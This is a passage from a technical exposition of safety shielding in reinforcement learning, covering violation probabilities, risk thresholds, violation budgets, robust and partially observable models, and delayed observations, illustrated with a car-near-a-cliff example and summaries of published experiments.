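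Reversibility neither implies safety nor follows from it. The car in the running example has no reverse gear. If it parks in $(1,0)$, one cell from the edge, it can stay there forever without harm, so the state is winning, but the car can never return to where it started. Conversely, the robot that must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps can still walk back to its starting cell after a third, so its position is reversible even though it has broken the rule.

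The second example depends on what counts as the state. In the product of grid and safety automaton, the robot starts in a pair with $q_0$ and ends up in one with $q_{fail}$, which the automaton never leaves, so the robot can return to its cell but not to its starting pair. When the state includes the automaton's state, a guaranteed way back to the starting state implies safety, provided the starting state is winning, because the agent can return without harm and then avoid harm from there. The return policy then serves as a backup policy. But this standard is so strict that a shield enforcing it would never let the car leave its parking space.

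Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that no set of safe states, or of safe state-action pairs, can define safety, because the same action can belong to both a safe and an unsafe policy. The winning region can still be a set of states because it requires the agent to avoid harm with certainty. When some risk is acceptable, safety also depends on how often the agent takes that risk. Suppose an action strands the agent 1% of the time, and the agent must get home with a probability of at least 0.8. A policy that takes the action 22 times gets home with a probability of just over 0.80, but a 23rd attempt lowers the probability to 0.79.

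## Safe states when harm has a probability

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test their shields on, among other tasks, a robot in a 15-by-15 grid with walls, bombs and medic cells. In a medic cell, the robot always makes the move it chose. Elsewhere, it does so with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips, making one of the other possible moves. The definition of a winning state lets the environment do anything the model permits, so the robot may slip at every step, always towards a bomb. Wherever an open path leads to a bomb, the robot cannot be certain of avoiding it. The winning region is therefore little more than the medic cells, and a worst-case shield would never let the robot leave them. No such shield exists for a robot that starts on an open path to a bomb.

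However, a robot next to a medic cell and far from any bomb is in very little danger, because it would have to slip several times in the wrong directions to reach one. A shield can account for this if its definition of safety weights harmful continuations by their probability.

### The minimal violation probability

The violation probability of a state is the probability that a run from there ever reaches a state labelled unsafe. It depends on the policy. The minimal violation probability $\beta(s)$ is its value under the policy that makes it smallest. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, characterise it by the equation

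$$\beta(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is labelled unsafe,} \\ \min_{a \in A} \sum_{s' \in S} P(s,a)(s')\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The risk of an action is the average of the risks of the states it can lead to, and the risk of a state is the risk of its least risky action. If the specification needs memory, $s$ stands for a pair of an environment state and an automaton state.

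More than one function can satisfy this equation. For example, setting $\beta(s) = 1$ for all states always satisfies it, since the minimum of several ones is one. The minimal violation probability is the smallest solution, just as the winning region is the largest set that survives the deletion algorithm. In a finite model, a state is winning exactly when $\beta(s) = 0$.

Suppose the car approaching the cliff is hit by a gust with probability 0.1 on each step that it moves. Braking is still the best response. From speed 4, a braking car moves for three more steps and covers 6 cells, plus one for each gust.

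| Distance at speed 4 | The car falls if | Minimal violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | it brakes, with or without gusts | 1 |
| 7 | at least one gust comes | 0.271 |
| 8 | at least two gusts come | 0.028 |
| 9 | three gusts come | 0.001 |
| 10 | (it cannot fall) | 0 |

The equation gives the same numbers one step at a time. Braking in $(7,4)$ leads to $(4,3)$ without a gust and to $(3,3)$ with one, so $\beta(7,4) = 0.9 \cdot 0.19 + 0.1 \cdot 1 = 0.271$.

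A designer can choose a threshold and call a state safe if its minimal violation probability is at or below that threshold. The table shows the smallest safe distance for several thresholds.

| Threshold | $v=2$ | $v=3$ | $v=4$ | $v=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 |

The top row is the winning region. Accepting a risk of 5 per cent saves two cells at speeds 4 and 5 but none at speed 2, where a single gust determines the outcome and has a probability above 5 per cent. The state $(6,4)$ is unsafe at every threshold below 1.

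Programs usually compute $\beta$ by value iteration, which starts with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After $k$ rounds, the value of a state is the smallest possible probability of harm within $k$ steps. These values approach $\beta$ from below, so a shield that uses them can underestimate the risk. For $(7,4)$, the values after one, two and three rounds are 0, 0.01 and 0.271, so a program that stopped after two rounds would report a risk of 1 per cent when the true risk is 27 per cent. In their 2025 paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore build the shield from an upper bound on $\beta$, and require that applying the right-hand side to this bound never increases it. Variants of value iteration, such as interval iteration, compute such bounds to any desired precision.

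A threshold does not help if every step carries some unavoidable risk, as it would for the slipping robot in a grid without medic cells. The shield then needs a finite horizon. In an example from Pranger and Könighofer, the shield applies a threshold of 0.05 to the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. An unavoidable risk of one in a million per step is negligible over 15 steps and adds up to only about 0.1 per cent over a thousand.

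### Risk under a given policy and under the best one

The number $\beta(s)$ describes what the agent could achieve, which may be very different from what it will do. Goodall and Belardinelli define a separate set of states for each. For a policy $\pi$ and a threshold $\epsilon$,

$$S(\pi,\epsilon) = \{ s \mid \mathbb{P}_\pi(s \models \Diamond\,\mathit{unsafe}) < \epsilon \},$$

where $\Diamond\,\mathit{unsafe}$ means "eventually unsafe". The larger set

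$$S^*(\epsilon) = \{ s \mid \inf_\pi \mathbb{P}_\pi(s \models \Diamond\,\mathit{unsafe}) < \epsilon \}$$

contains every state from which some policy keeps the risk below $\epsilon$. They call both probabilistic safe sets, and $S(\pi,\epsilon)$ is always a subset of $S^*(\epsilon)$.

One driver holds the car's speed while it is more than 8 cells from the edge and then brakes as hard as possible. From $(12,4)$, this driver reaches $(8,4)$ with probability 0.9 and $(7,4)$ with probability 0.1, and so falls with probability $0.9 \cdot 0.028 + 0.1 \cdot 0.271 = 0.0523$. A driver who brakes at once does not fall. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $(12,4)$ is therefore in $S^*(\epsilon)$ but not in $S(\pi,\epsilon)$, where $\pi$ is the policy of the driver who waits.

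A shield should evaluate an action by what happens if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible, because that determines whether the shield could still rescue the agent. Goodall and Belardinelli say that Recovery RL, an earlier method, instead evaluates actions by the risk of the agent's combined behaviour, in which control switches between the task policy and the recovery policy. They argue that this can make the safe region smaller than necessary. For the driver who waits, it would rule out $(12,4)$, although braking there is perfectly safe.

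RECREG isn't given the safest policy, so it has to learn it. It trains a backup policy to minimise total cost, where each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and the agent can never leave an unsafe state. With ordinary discounting, the policy might learn to postpone a violation rather than prevent it. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore apply the discount factor only after the violation. Every run with a violation then has a total cost of $1/(1-\gamma)$, no matter when the violation occurs, so the policy with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest violation probability.

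### Absolute and relative thresholds

The risk of an action follows from the risks of the next states:

$$\mathit{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s' \in S} P(s,a)(s')\,\beta(s').$$

The shields of Pranger and Könighofer use an absolute threshold $\delta$ and allow an action if its risk is at most $\delta$. In $(12,4)$, braking has a risk of 0, holding speed has a risk of 0.0523, and accelerating makes a fall certain. A threshold of 0.05 allows only braking, and one of 0.06 also allows holding speed.

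If the driver holds speed and a gust comes, the car is in $(7,4)$, where the least risky action, braking, still has a risk of 0.271. No action meets the threshold, so the shield falls back on braking. The risk of the original decision to hold speed stays at 0.0523, because the calculation already assumed that the driver would brake in $(7,4)$.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the best one available in the same state. For a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1, their shield allows action $a$ if

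$$\delta \cdot \mathit{risk}(s,a) \le \min_{a' \in A} \mathit{risk}(s,a').$$

With $\delta = 0.8$, an action may be up to 1.25 times as risky as the safest one. Suppose a drone in a storm can choose between routes with risks of 0.2 and 0.25. The relative rule allows both, but an absolute threshold of 0.05 allows neither, so the shield falls back on the safer route. On a calm day, with risks of 0.0001 and 0.001, the absolute threshold allows both routes, while the relative rule forbids the second even though it is safe by any ordinary standard.

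The relative rule always leaves the agent at least one action, so the shield never needs a fallback. But it does not define a safe state, since an action with a risk of 0.9 is allowed if no safer one is available. Where a riskless action exists, the rule forbids every action with any risk, as a worst-case shield would. In 2025, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues objected that the method gives no formal guarantee for the resulting policy and can violate the safety requirement in practice.

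A designer can use probabilities for some parts of a model and assume the worst case for others. Pranger and Könighofer's software also accepts models in which an adversary makes some of the choices. For the car's shield, the designer could assume the worst about gusts, whose frequency is hard to estimate, and use a measured probability for brake failure.

### A limit on each step and a limit on the run

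An absolute threshold guarantees a probability of harm of at most $\delta$ only if the agent takes one risky action and then behaves as safely as possible.

Suppose a delivery drone passes a building at every step. Each pass carries an independent 1 per cent risk of a collision, and the drone can land safely at any time. The risk of each pass is calculated as if the drone will land afterwards, so it is 0.01, and a shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows the pass. The calculation is repeated at every step without counting the risk of earlier passes, so the shield allows every pass. The probability of a collision within 100 passes is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

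If the drone must complete its round with a collision risk of at most 5 per cent, the shield has to account for the risk the drone has already taken.

In RECREG, as in their recovery shield for unknown dynamics, Goodall and Belardinelli give each step its own limit $\epsilon_t$. The task policy may act at step $t$ only if the risk of its action, followed by the backup policy, is below $\epsilon_t$. The limits for all steps must add up to no more than the permitted total $\epsilon$. For runs of known length $T$, the limit can be $\epsilon/T$ at every step. For endless runs, they suggest

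$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14159…, not a policy. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is about 0.03 at the opening step, 0.0076 at the next and 0.0003 at the tenth.

Whenever the shield allows an action of the task policy at step $t$, the probability of harm from that action, and from the backup policy's actions until the task policy acts again, is below $\epsilon_t$. The proof shows that the probability of harm over the whole run is at most the sum of these limits. It does not depend on the task policy, so the bound also holds while that policy is still learning.

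The theorem also allows the backup policy to have some risk from the starting state, as long as this is below $\epsilon$, but the proof has a gap in this case. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05, with limits of 0.01 for the first step, 0.04 for the second and zero after that, and every action in the starting state causes harm with probability 0.04. This exceeds the first limit, so the shield lets the backup policy act. If the agent avoids harm, it reaches a state where the backup policy has no risk but the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.039. The shield allows this action because its risk is below the second limit. All the conditions of the theorem hold, but the run ends in harm with a probability of about 0.077. The bound is correct if the backup policy starts with no risk. Otherwise, the designer has to subtract its initial risk from $\epsilon$ before dividing the rest among the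 steps.

Fixed limits also leave much of the permitted risk unused. For the drone, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 100 steps, the equal limits are 0.0005 each, so the shield allows no pass. The shrinking limits allow a pass only at the first step. Five passes would have a total risk of 4.9 per cent, which is within the permitted 5 per cent.

Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that equal limits are typically too conservative and describe a version that keeps a running balance. After each action, they subtract only the risk of immediate harm and then rescale the balance, given that the agent has survived. Subtracting the action's whole future risk would count the same danger several times, since the next action's risk includes part of it. For the drone, a balance of $y$ becomes $(y - 0.01)/0.99$ after each pass. Starting from 0.05, it falls to 0.0404, 0.0307, 0.0209, 0.0110 and 0.0010, so the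 drone can pass five times before it has to land.

### The violation budget

*Probabilistic Shielding* makes this balance part of the state. Alongside the environment state $s$, the shield stores a number $y$ between 0 and 1, the highest violation probability still permitted from here on. The 2025 paper calls it a safety level, and *Robust Shielding* calls it a violation budget. The agent chooses an action $a$ and also a budget $v(s')$ for each state that might come next. The choice must meet two conditions:

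- No state gets less than it needs: $v(s') \ge \beta(s')$.
- The average of the new budgets is no higher than the old one: $\sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\,v(s') \le y$.

The budget can rise as well as fall. Suppose the car is in $(12,4)$ with a budget of 0.06 and the agent chooses to hold speed. If no gust comes, the car will be in $(8,4)$ and need a budget of at least 0.028. If a gust comes, it will be in $(7,4)$ and need at least 0.271, more than four times its current budget. The average requirement is 0.0523, so the shield allows the action, and the agent may distribute the small surplus in any way.

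Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply the second condition to the average over the agent's own random choices. Holding speed needs a budget of 0.0523 here and braking needs none, so a driver with a budget of 0.05 may hold speed with a probability of up to $0.05/0.0523$, or about 96 per cent, and must brake otherwise.

The two conditions together bound the risk of the whole run. A state labelled unsafe has $\beta = 1$, so its budget must be 1. The expected budget starts at the permitted total $p$ and never increases. It is always at least the probability that harm has already occurred, because each run that ended in harm contributes a budget of 1. That probability therefore never exceeds $p$.

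Including the remaining budget in the state makes safety a property of the state again. Moldovan and Abbeel argued that no set of states can define safety once some risk is acceptable, because it matters how often the agent takes the risk. The budget keeps track of this, as the automaton did for the bomb rule, where it mattered how long the robot had been on a bomb. In the notation of *Robust Shielding*, a state is now a triple $(s,q,y)$ of environment state, automaton state and remaining budget, and it is safe if $\beta(s,q) \le y$. From the same position in front of a building, the drone may make another pass when $y = 0.03$, but when $y = 0.001$ it may do so only with a probability of about 10 per cent.

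The budget also limits how much the shield sacrifices. As the upper bound on $\beta$ approaches the true value of $\beta$, the best policy the shield allows approaches the best policy that meets the limit on the whole run, according to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Step limits don't guarantee this, because they may exclude a policy that takes one large risk at a late step even if its total risk is acceptable.

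### Uncertain probabilities

All these calculations require the transition probabilities. If real gusts are twice as frequent as in the model, $(8,4)$ has a violation probability of 0.104 instead of 0.028.

In *Robust Shielding*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume only that the probabilities for each state and action lie in a known set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. They call such a model a robust MDP and treat it as a game. The agent chooses actions, and an adversary chooses probabilities from the set, possibly different ones each time. The robust violation probability satisfies

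$$\beta(s) = \inf_{a \in A}\ \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s' \in S} \mu(s')\,\beta(s')$$

for every state not labelled unsafe. The budget rule changes in the same way, so the average of the new budgets must not exceed the old budget even under the worst probabilities in the set.

Suppose the designer knows only that the gust probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2. More gusts are always worse for the car, so the adversary picks 0.2.

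| Distance at speed 4 | Gust probability 0.1 | Between 0.05 and 0.2 | Between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.271 | 0.488 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.104 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the smallest safe distance rises from 8 to 9. In the last column, nothing is known about the gust probability, so every threshold below 1 gives the winning region. The worst-case definition is therefore the special case of the robust one in which the designer knows what can happen but not how often.

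Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the abstraction, their shield is sound and approximately optimal for the robust MDP. Every policy the shield admits meets the limit for all probabilities in the sets, and no other policy that meets it for all of them has a much higher return than the best admitted one. The difference is zero if $\beta$ is known exactly. Otherwise it depends on the precision of the bound on $\beta$ and on the slack, which is the permitted risk minus the bound at the starting state. For example, if rewards are between $-1$ and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is off by at most 0.001 and the slack is 0.049, then the shield lowers the best return by at most 4, where the maximum possible return is 100.

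The comparison covers only policies that are safe for every probability in the sets. If the car starts in $(8,4)$ and the risk limit is 0.05, no robust shield exists for the wider range of gusts, even though the true risk may well be 0.028.

For their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimated the sets from samples, so that all the true probabilities lay inside them with 95 per cent confidence. They compared four shields. One used the exact probabilities, one treated estimated probabilities as if they were exact, and two were robust. One of the robust shields knew in advance which transitions were possible, and the other had to find out. The tests covered three tasks in two versions each:

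- In media streaming, an agent fills a data buffer with a slow or a fast action and loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. In one version, it may use the fast action at most 50 times in 100 steps, and must keep to this with a probability of at least 0.5.
- In the grid with bombs, the slipping robot must avoid all bombs with a probability of at least 0.5. In the other version, it may step on a bomb but must reach medical help within ten steps and stay there for two, with a probability of at least 0.99. This rule needs an automaton with 22 states.
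- In a small Pacman game, the agent collects coins and must avoid a ghost with a probability of at least 0.95, or 0.5 when Pacman also slips. The coins have no bearing on safety, so the shield ignores them and needs only 4,624 states. With the coins, the number would be up to $2^{28}$ times larger.

The robust shields met the required probability throughout. The shield that treated its estimates as exact often fell below it with small and medium numbers of samples, although its rewards were high. With few samples, rewards were much lower under the robust shields, and in slippery Pacman the sets were at times so large that no shield could meet the limit. As samples increased to as many as 20,000 per state and action, rewards came close to those of the shield with exact probabilities.

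The experiments support the ranking of the methods better than they support the exact limits. Each evaluation consisted of 15 runs, so a single failure lowers the measured safety probability to 0.93. Averaging over training and over three repetitions helps but can hardly confirm a probability of 0.99, for which the evidence is the proof.

### Limits on expected cost

Constrained Markov decision processes offer an older way to limit risk. Each step has a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

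$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_c^t\, c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the limit and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs.

A limit $d$ on expected discounted cost is generally not a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose that each collision costs 1 and $d = 0.1$. One policy collides once in one run out of 10, and another collides ten times in one run out of 100. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 before discounting, but their violation probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01. Discounting adds the same distortion as it does for penalties. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a policy that always crashes at step 500 would meet the limit.

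The difference disappears under a particular choice of costs. In an appendix to *Robust Shielding*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assign a cost of 1 only to the step into an unsafe state, let the run stay there at no further cost, and do not discount. The expected total cost then equals the violation probability, so a constrained MDP with $d = p$ expresses the same requirement as a violation budget. However, only the shield enforces it from the start of training.

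This equivalence also shows that a policy can meet a limit on the whole run even though some runs carry more risk than the limit. For finite models without discounting, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that some optimal policy chooses at random, once at the start, between at most two fixed ways of behaving. Suppose that a shortcut ends in a crash with probability 0.2, a detour never does, and the limit is 0.05. The agent may then take the shortcut in a quarter of all runs, and in those runs its passengers face four times the permitted risk. Preventing this requires a limit on the risk of each state the agent enters, in addition to the limit on the run.

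### Step limits and budgets in experiments

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with the budget shield of 2025 on four tasks. Both methods knew the exact transition probabilities.

| Task | Required safety probability | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | Budget shield: return | Budget shield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
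| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

Two averages, 0.951 and 0.985, are below the requirement, but by no more than the reported margin of error. RECREG earned more reward on every task, although in theory the budget shield excludes fewer good policies. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the difficulty of learning with a budget. The agent has to choose a budget for every possible next state as well as an action, and the set of choices grows quickly with the number of actions and next states.

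They also tested two versions of RECREG that start without the transition probabilities. One estimates them from experience, and the other learns the risk of each action directly. Goodall and Belardinelli write that both reached the required safety probability in almost all cases. In their tables, however, each version's average safety probability over ten repetitions fell short of the requirement in four of the nine settings. Most of the gaps were small, such as 0.980 instead of 0.99. The largest was in Pacman, where the version that learns risk directly stayed safe in 89.4 per cent of runs instead of 99 per cent. The version that estimates the probabilities reached 98.4 per cent there but earned almost no reward, with a normalised return of 0.063 against 0.912.

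None of the nine methods in the main comparison avoided the ghost in at least 99 per cent of runs of this game. Q-learning, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, avoided it in only 39.6 per cent. Constrained Policy Optimization, a method for constrained MDPs, reached 97.3 per cent with about half the normalised return. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute RECREG's shortfalls to the large state spaces, which make exploration and estimation harder. The guarantee for the versions that learn applies only after the agent has visited every state and action often enough, or once learning has converged.

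For tasks with camera images, RECREG was combined with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate the future. In *Seaquest*, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield reduced the violation rate from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000, and the average score rose from 2,440 to 2,700, an increase within the margin of error. In three simulated driving tasks, the shield cut violations by roughly 90 per cent or more, but returns fell from 22.2 to 17.3 in the easiest task and by more than half in the other two.

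In these experiments, the limit was 0.01 at every step. The limits add up to 10 over the 1,000 steps of a driving run, and to as much as 270 in *Seaquest*, where a run can last 27,000 steps. A probability can't exceed 1, so a bound this large guarantees nothing. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that treating the step limit as a freely adjustable setting gives up the formal guarantee.

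## Safe states when information is partial or several agents act

The shields described so far take the exact state of the system as input. If a robot's sensors give the same reading in two different states, the robot cannot always tell which one it is in, so a state can be winning without being safe for that robot.

When an agent cannot tell two states apart, it may have no action that is safe in both, even if each state has a safe action. For example, suppose an agent on a mountain path has to step left or right. In state $s_L$ there is a cliff on the left, and in state $s_R$ there is one on the right. Both states are winning, because the agent can step right in $s_L$ and left in $s_R$. But if the two states look alike to the agent, neither step is safe, since each leads over the edge in one of them.

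### Safety over the belief support

The standard model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a set $Z$ of observations to the ordinary model, and a function $O$, where $O(z \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $z$ in state $s$. The agent sees only $z$, but it can keep a list of all the states compatible with its actions and observations so far. This set of states is its belief support, written $C$ here. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new belief support is

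$$C' = \{\, s' \in S : O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s,a)(s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in C \,\}.$$

The definition of a winning state carries over, with sets in place of states. A belief support $C$ is winning if the agent has a strategy, based only on what it observes, that avoids harm from every state in $C$. The deletion algorithm also works as before. It starts with all sets that contain no state labelled unsafe, and repeatedly deletes any set from which every action can lead, after some observation, to a set outside the remaining collection. The set $\{s_L, s_R\}$ is deleted in the first round, while $\{s_L\}$ and $\{s_R\}$ both stay.

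A shield can be unsafe even if it allows only the actions that an ordinary shield would allow in every state of $C$. Suppose the agent knows that it is in a state $s_0$, one step before the cliffs, and a step forward takes it to $s_L$ or $s_R$ by chance. Both are winning, so an ordinary shield allows the step. A shield that works with belief supports forbids it, because the next belief support would be $\{s_L, s_R\}$. If the agent could stop and look around before stepping sideways, that set would split into $\{s_L\}$ and $\{s_R\}$, and the step forward would be safe. Whether an action is safe now therefore depends on what the agent can find out later.

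Uncertainty is less of a problem for the car approaching the cliff in gusty wind. A driver who cannot tell $(10,4)$ from $(15,4)$ is still in a winning position, because braking is right in both. The shield only has to forbid holding speed, which it would allow in $(15,4)$ if the distance were known.

### What the shield has to know

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined shields of this kind with deep reinforcement learning. Their specifications require the agent never to enter a state in the set AVOID and to reach a state in the set REACH with probability one. The shield relies on an earlier result by Junges, Jansen and Seshia, who proved that whether the agent can meet such a specification depends only on the belief support, meaning which states the agent thinks are possible, and not on how likely it thinks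 each one is.

The shield therefore requires only the possible initial states, the possible transitions and the observations each state can produce, not their probabilities. If the specification only defines what to avoid, the model may include transitions that never occur in reality, as long as it includes all those that do. (The paper's sentence introducing this theorem reverses the condition, but the formula is clear.) If the specification includes a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an imaginary one could add a route to the goal that does not exist in reality.

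A shield keeps the agent out of dead ends but cannot push it towards the goal. Because the agent avoids dead ends, it will eventually reach the goal if it keeps trying every allowed action, though Carr and colleagues give no limit on how long this takes.

### A shield against a state estimator

A state estimator is a program that tracks only the belief support, and it needs much less computation than a shield. Carr and colleagues asked whether giving the agent this information would be enough without a shield. They tested agents on six grid tasks, such as guiding a rover with noisy sensors to its goal before its battery runs out, and escaping a faster robot with a limited field of view.

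The estimator alone did not keep the agents safe. It uses information about the past, so an unshielded agent still has to learn from experience that an action can lead to AVOID. The estimator may reduce harm indirectly. In the paper's example, switching on a light is useful unless there is a gas leak, and an agent that can tell whether there is a leak learns this exception sooner.

For agents trained with REINFORCE, the paper reports the following numbers of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. The caption labels them violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be totals.

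| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The last row shows the most surprising result. When the researchers gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield, the agent learned to manage almost perfectly without it. They suggest this approach when a shield is too strict and an occasional violation is tolerable.

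Shields also sped up learning, by more than the estimator did. In *Obstacle*, a maze with traps, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps on average. The estimator still helped shielded agents. Without it, the shielded agent in this maze spent roughly 2,000 episodes working out what its observations meant.

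In *Evade*, the task with the faster robot, the shield made little difference to the reward because it mostly blocked moves that would very rarely have ended in a collision. The agent can also scan the whole grid instead of moving, which shrinks its belief support. In one run illustrated in the paper, the shield blocked two of the moves and the agent scanned.

### Too many sets, and sets that are too large

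A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ possible belief supports. The smallest *Obstacle* maze has 37 states and so about 137 billion possible belief supports, though the agent can reach only a fraction of them. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into overlapping parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute a shield for each. While the agent runs, each shield is applied to the states of the belief support that lie in its part, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

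Dividing the shield reduced the computing time for a maze with 257 states from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. For a maze with 401 states, computing the single shield timed out, while computing the divided one took 1,605 seconds. According to the abstract, the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before. But among the models whose sizes are listed in the paper's table, the largest that only the new method could handle is about five times as large as the largest that both methods could.

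The theorem in the 2025 paper proves that every run the combined shield allows stays out of AVOID, but not that the shield always leaves the agent an action. If $s_L$ lies in one quadrant and $s_R$ in the next, the first shield checks only $s_L$ and allows only a step to the right, while the second checks only $s_R$ and allows only a step to the left, so no action is allowed by both shields.

Belief supports have another weakness when observations come from a neural network. If the network can mistake any state for any other, even rarely, then every observation is possible in every state, and no observation removes a state from the set. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, say that the 2023 shield is sound but may be too conservative to use in such cases. They restore the probabilities that belief supports leave out by estimating, from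 labelled data, an interval for the chance of each observation in each state. From these intervals they compute a range of beliefs, each of which assigns a probability to every state. Their shield allows an action if, under every belief in the range, the probability that an ordinary full-information shield would allow it is at least a chosen threshold.

Their worked example has two states, $s_L$ and $s_R$. The agent starts with a belief between 0.4 and 0.6 that it is in $s_L$. It then makes an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in $s_L$ and 0.2 to 0.4 in $s_R$. In the worst case, the agent's initial belief in $s_L$ is 0.4, and the observation has a probability of 0.7 in $s_L$ and 0.4 in $s_R$. Multiplying each belief by the matching probability gives $s_L$ a weight of 0.28 and $s_R$ a weight of 0.24, so the new probability of $s_L$ is $0.28/0.52$, or about 0.54. In the best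 case it is about 0.87. The shield would allow a step to the right with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.6. The belief-support shield would allow no action, however many observations the agent made.

This method judges each action using a shield computed as if the true state will be known afterwards. It would therefore allow the step from $s_0$ towards the two cliffs, after which there might be no action that meets the threshold. Scarbro and Mangal start from a full-information shield because computing a shield for ranges of beliefs scales poorly. On four test problems, their shield and its variants made the agent safer than the alternatives they compared, but the version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

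### Acting on an old observation

Because of sensor and network delays, a shield's observation may be exact but out of date. An action is then safe only if it is safe in every state the system may have reached since the observation. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) calls these states the forward set. If the delay is at most $\delta$ steps, the shield knows the last observed state $s$ and the $\delta$ actions the agent has taken since. The forward set contains every state that those actions can lead to from $s$ under some behaviour of the environment.

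In still air, delay places no extra restrictions on the driver near the cliff, because the old position and the driver's actions since then determine the new position exactly. With gusts, delay makes the shield more restrictive. Suppose the last observation is $(19,4)$ and the driver has since held speed for one step. The car is now in $(15,4)$, or in $(14,4)$ if there was a gust. Holding speed again is allowed at 15 cells but not at 14, so the shield makes the driver brake.

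Delay can also turn winning states into losing ones, if the right action depends on something the shield has not yet seen. The delay-resilient shield has to choose its actions $\delta$ steps ahead, using a strategy of the form

$$\rho_\delta\colon S \times L \times A^\delta \to 2^A,$$

where $L$ is the set of the environment's moves and $A^\delta$ holds the queue of actions already sent. Turning this into an ordinary safety game makes the game grow exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use an algorithm that increases the delay gradually:

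1. Solve the game without delay and discard the losing states.
2. Solve it for a delay of one step on the remaining states, and discard those from which the agent can no longer win.
3. Repeat with longer delays up to $\delta$.

An agent that cannot win from a state with a short delay cannot win from it with a longer one, so the algorithm can delete such states before it considers longer delays. The worst-case running time is still exponential in $\delta$, but in practice the early deletions save a lot of computation.

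When the agent proposes a forbidden action, the shield needs a replacement. The paper tries two ways of ranking states to choose one. A state's robustness is the length of the shortest path from it to an unsafe state, and its controllability is the longest delay under which it remains winning. The shield picks the action with the best average score over the forward set. The two rankings can disagree sharply. In his thesis, Cano Córdoba constructs games where a state a fixed number of steps from an unsafe state tolerates an arbitrarily long delay. For example, the car parked one cell from the cliff can go over the edge in one step, but it can stay where it is without any observations.

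The researchers tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a driver program they had made more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached a crossing, and the shield had to prevent a collision however the other car accelerated or braked. In another, a pedestrian could move a metre in any direction every half-second. There were no collisions and no violations. With longer delays the shield braked earlier, and it often switched on and off several times because the other car did not take the worst possible actions. In the pedestrian scenario, the game occasionally entered states in which the shield had no allowed action left, which the researchers attribute to rounding positions and speeds to a grid.

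A third test measured the effect of delay. A robot collected treasures in a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. The figures are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps with the robustness ranking; controllability gave similar results. The last row shows how long it took to compute the shield for the pedestrian scenario, where one step is half a second.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
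|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions by the shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Computing time, pedestrian scenario (seconds) | 0.8 | 9 | 34 | 119 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected over a third fewer treasures because it had to keep further away from where it had last seen the child.

### Safe sets that depend on other agents

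Two vehicles wait at opposite ends of a bridge that can carry only one. Their joint state is winning as long as they do not both drive on. Each vehicle controls only its own actions, so whether one can safely enter the bridge depends on what the other will do.

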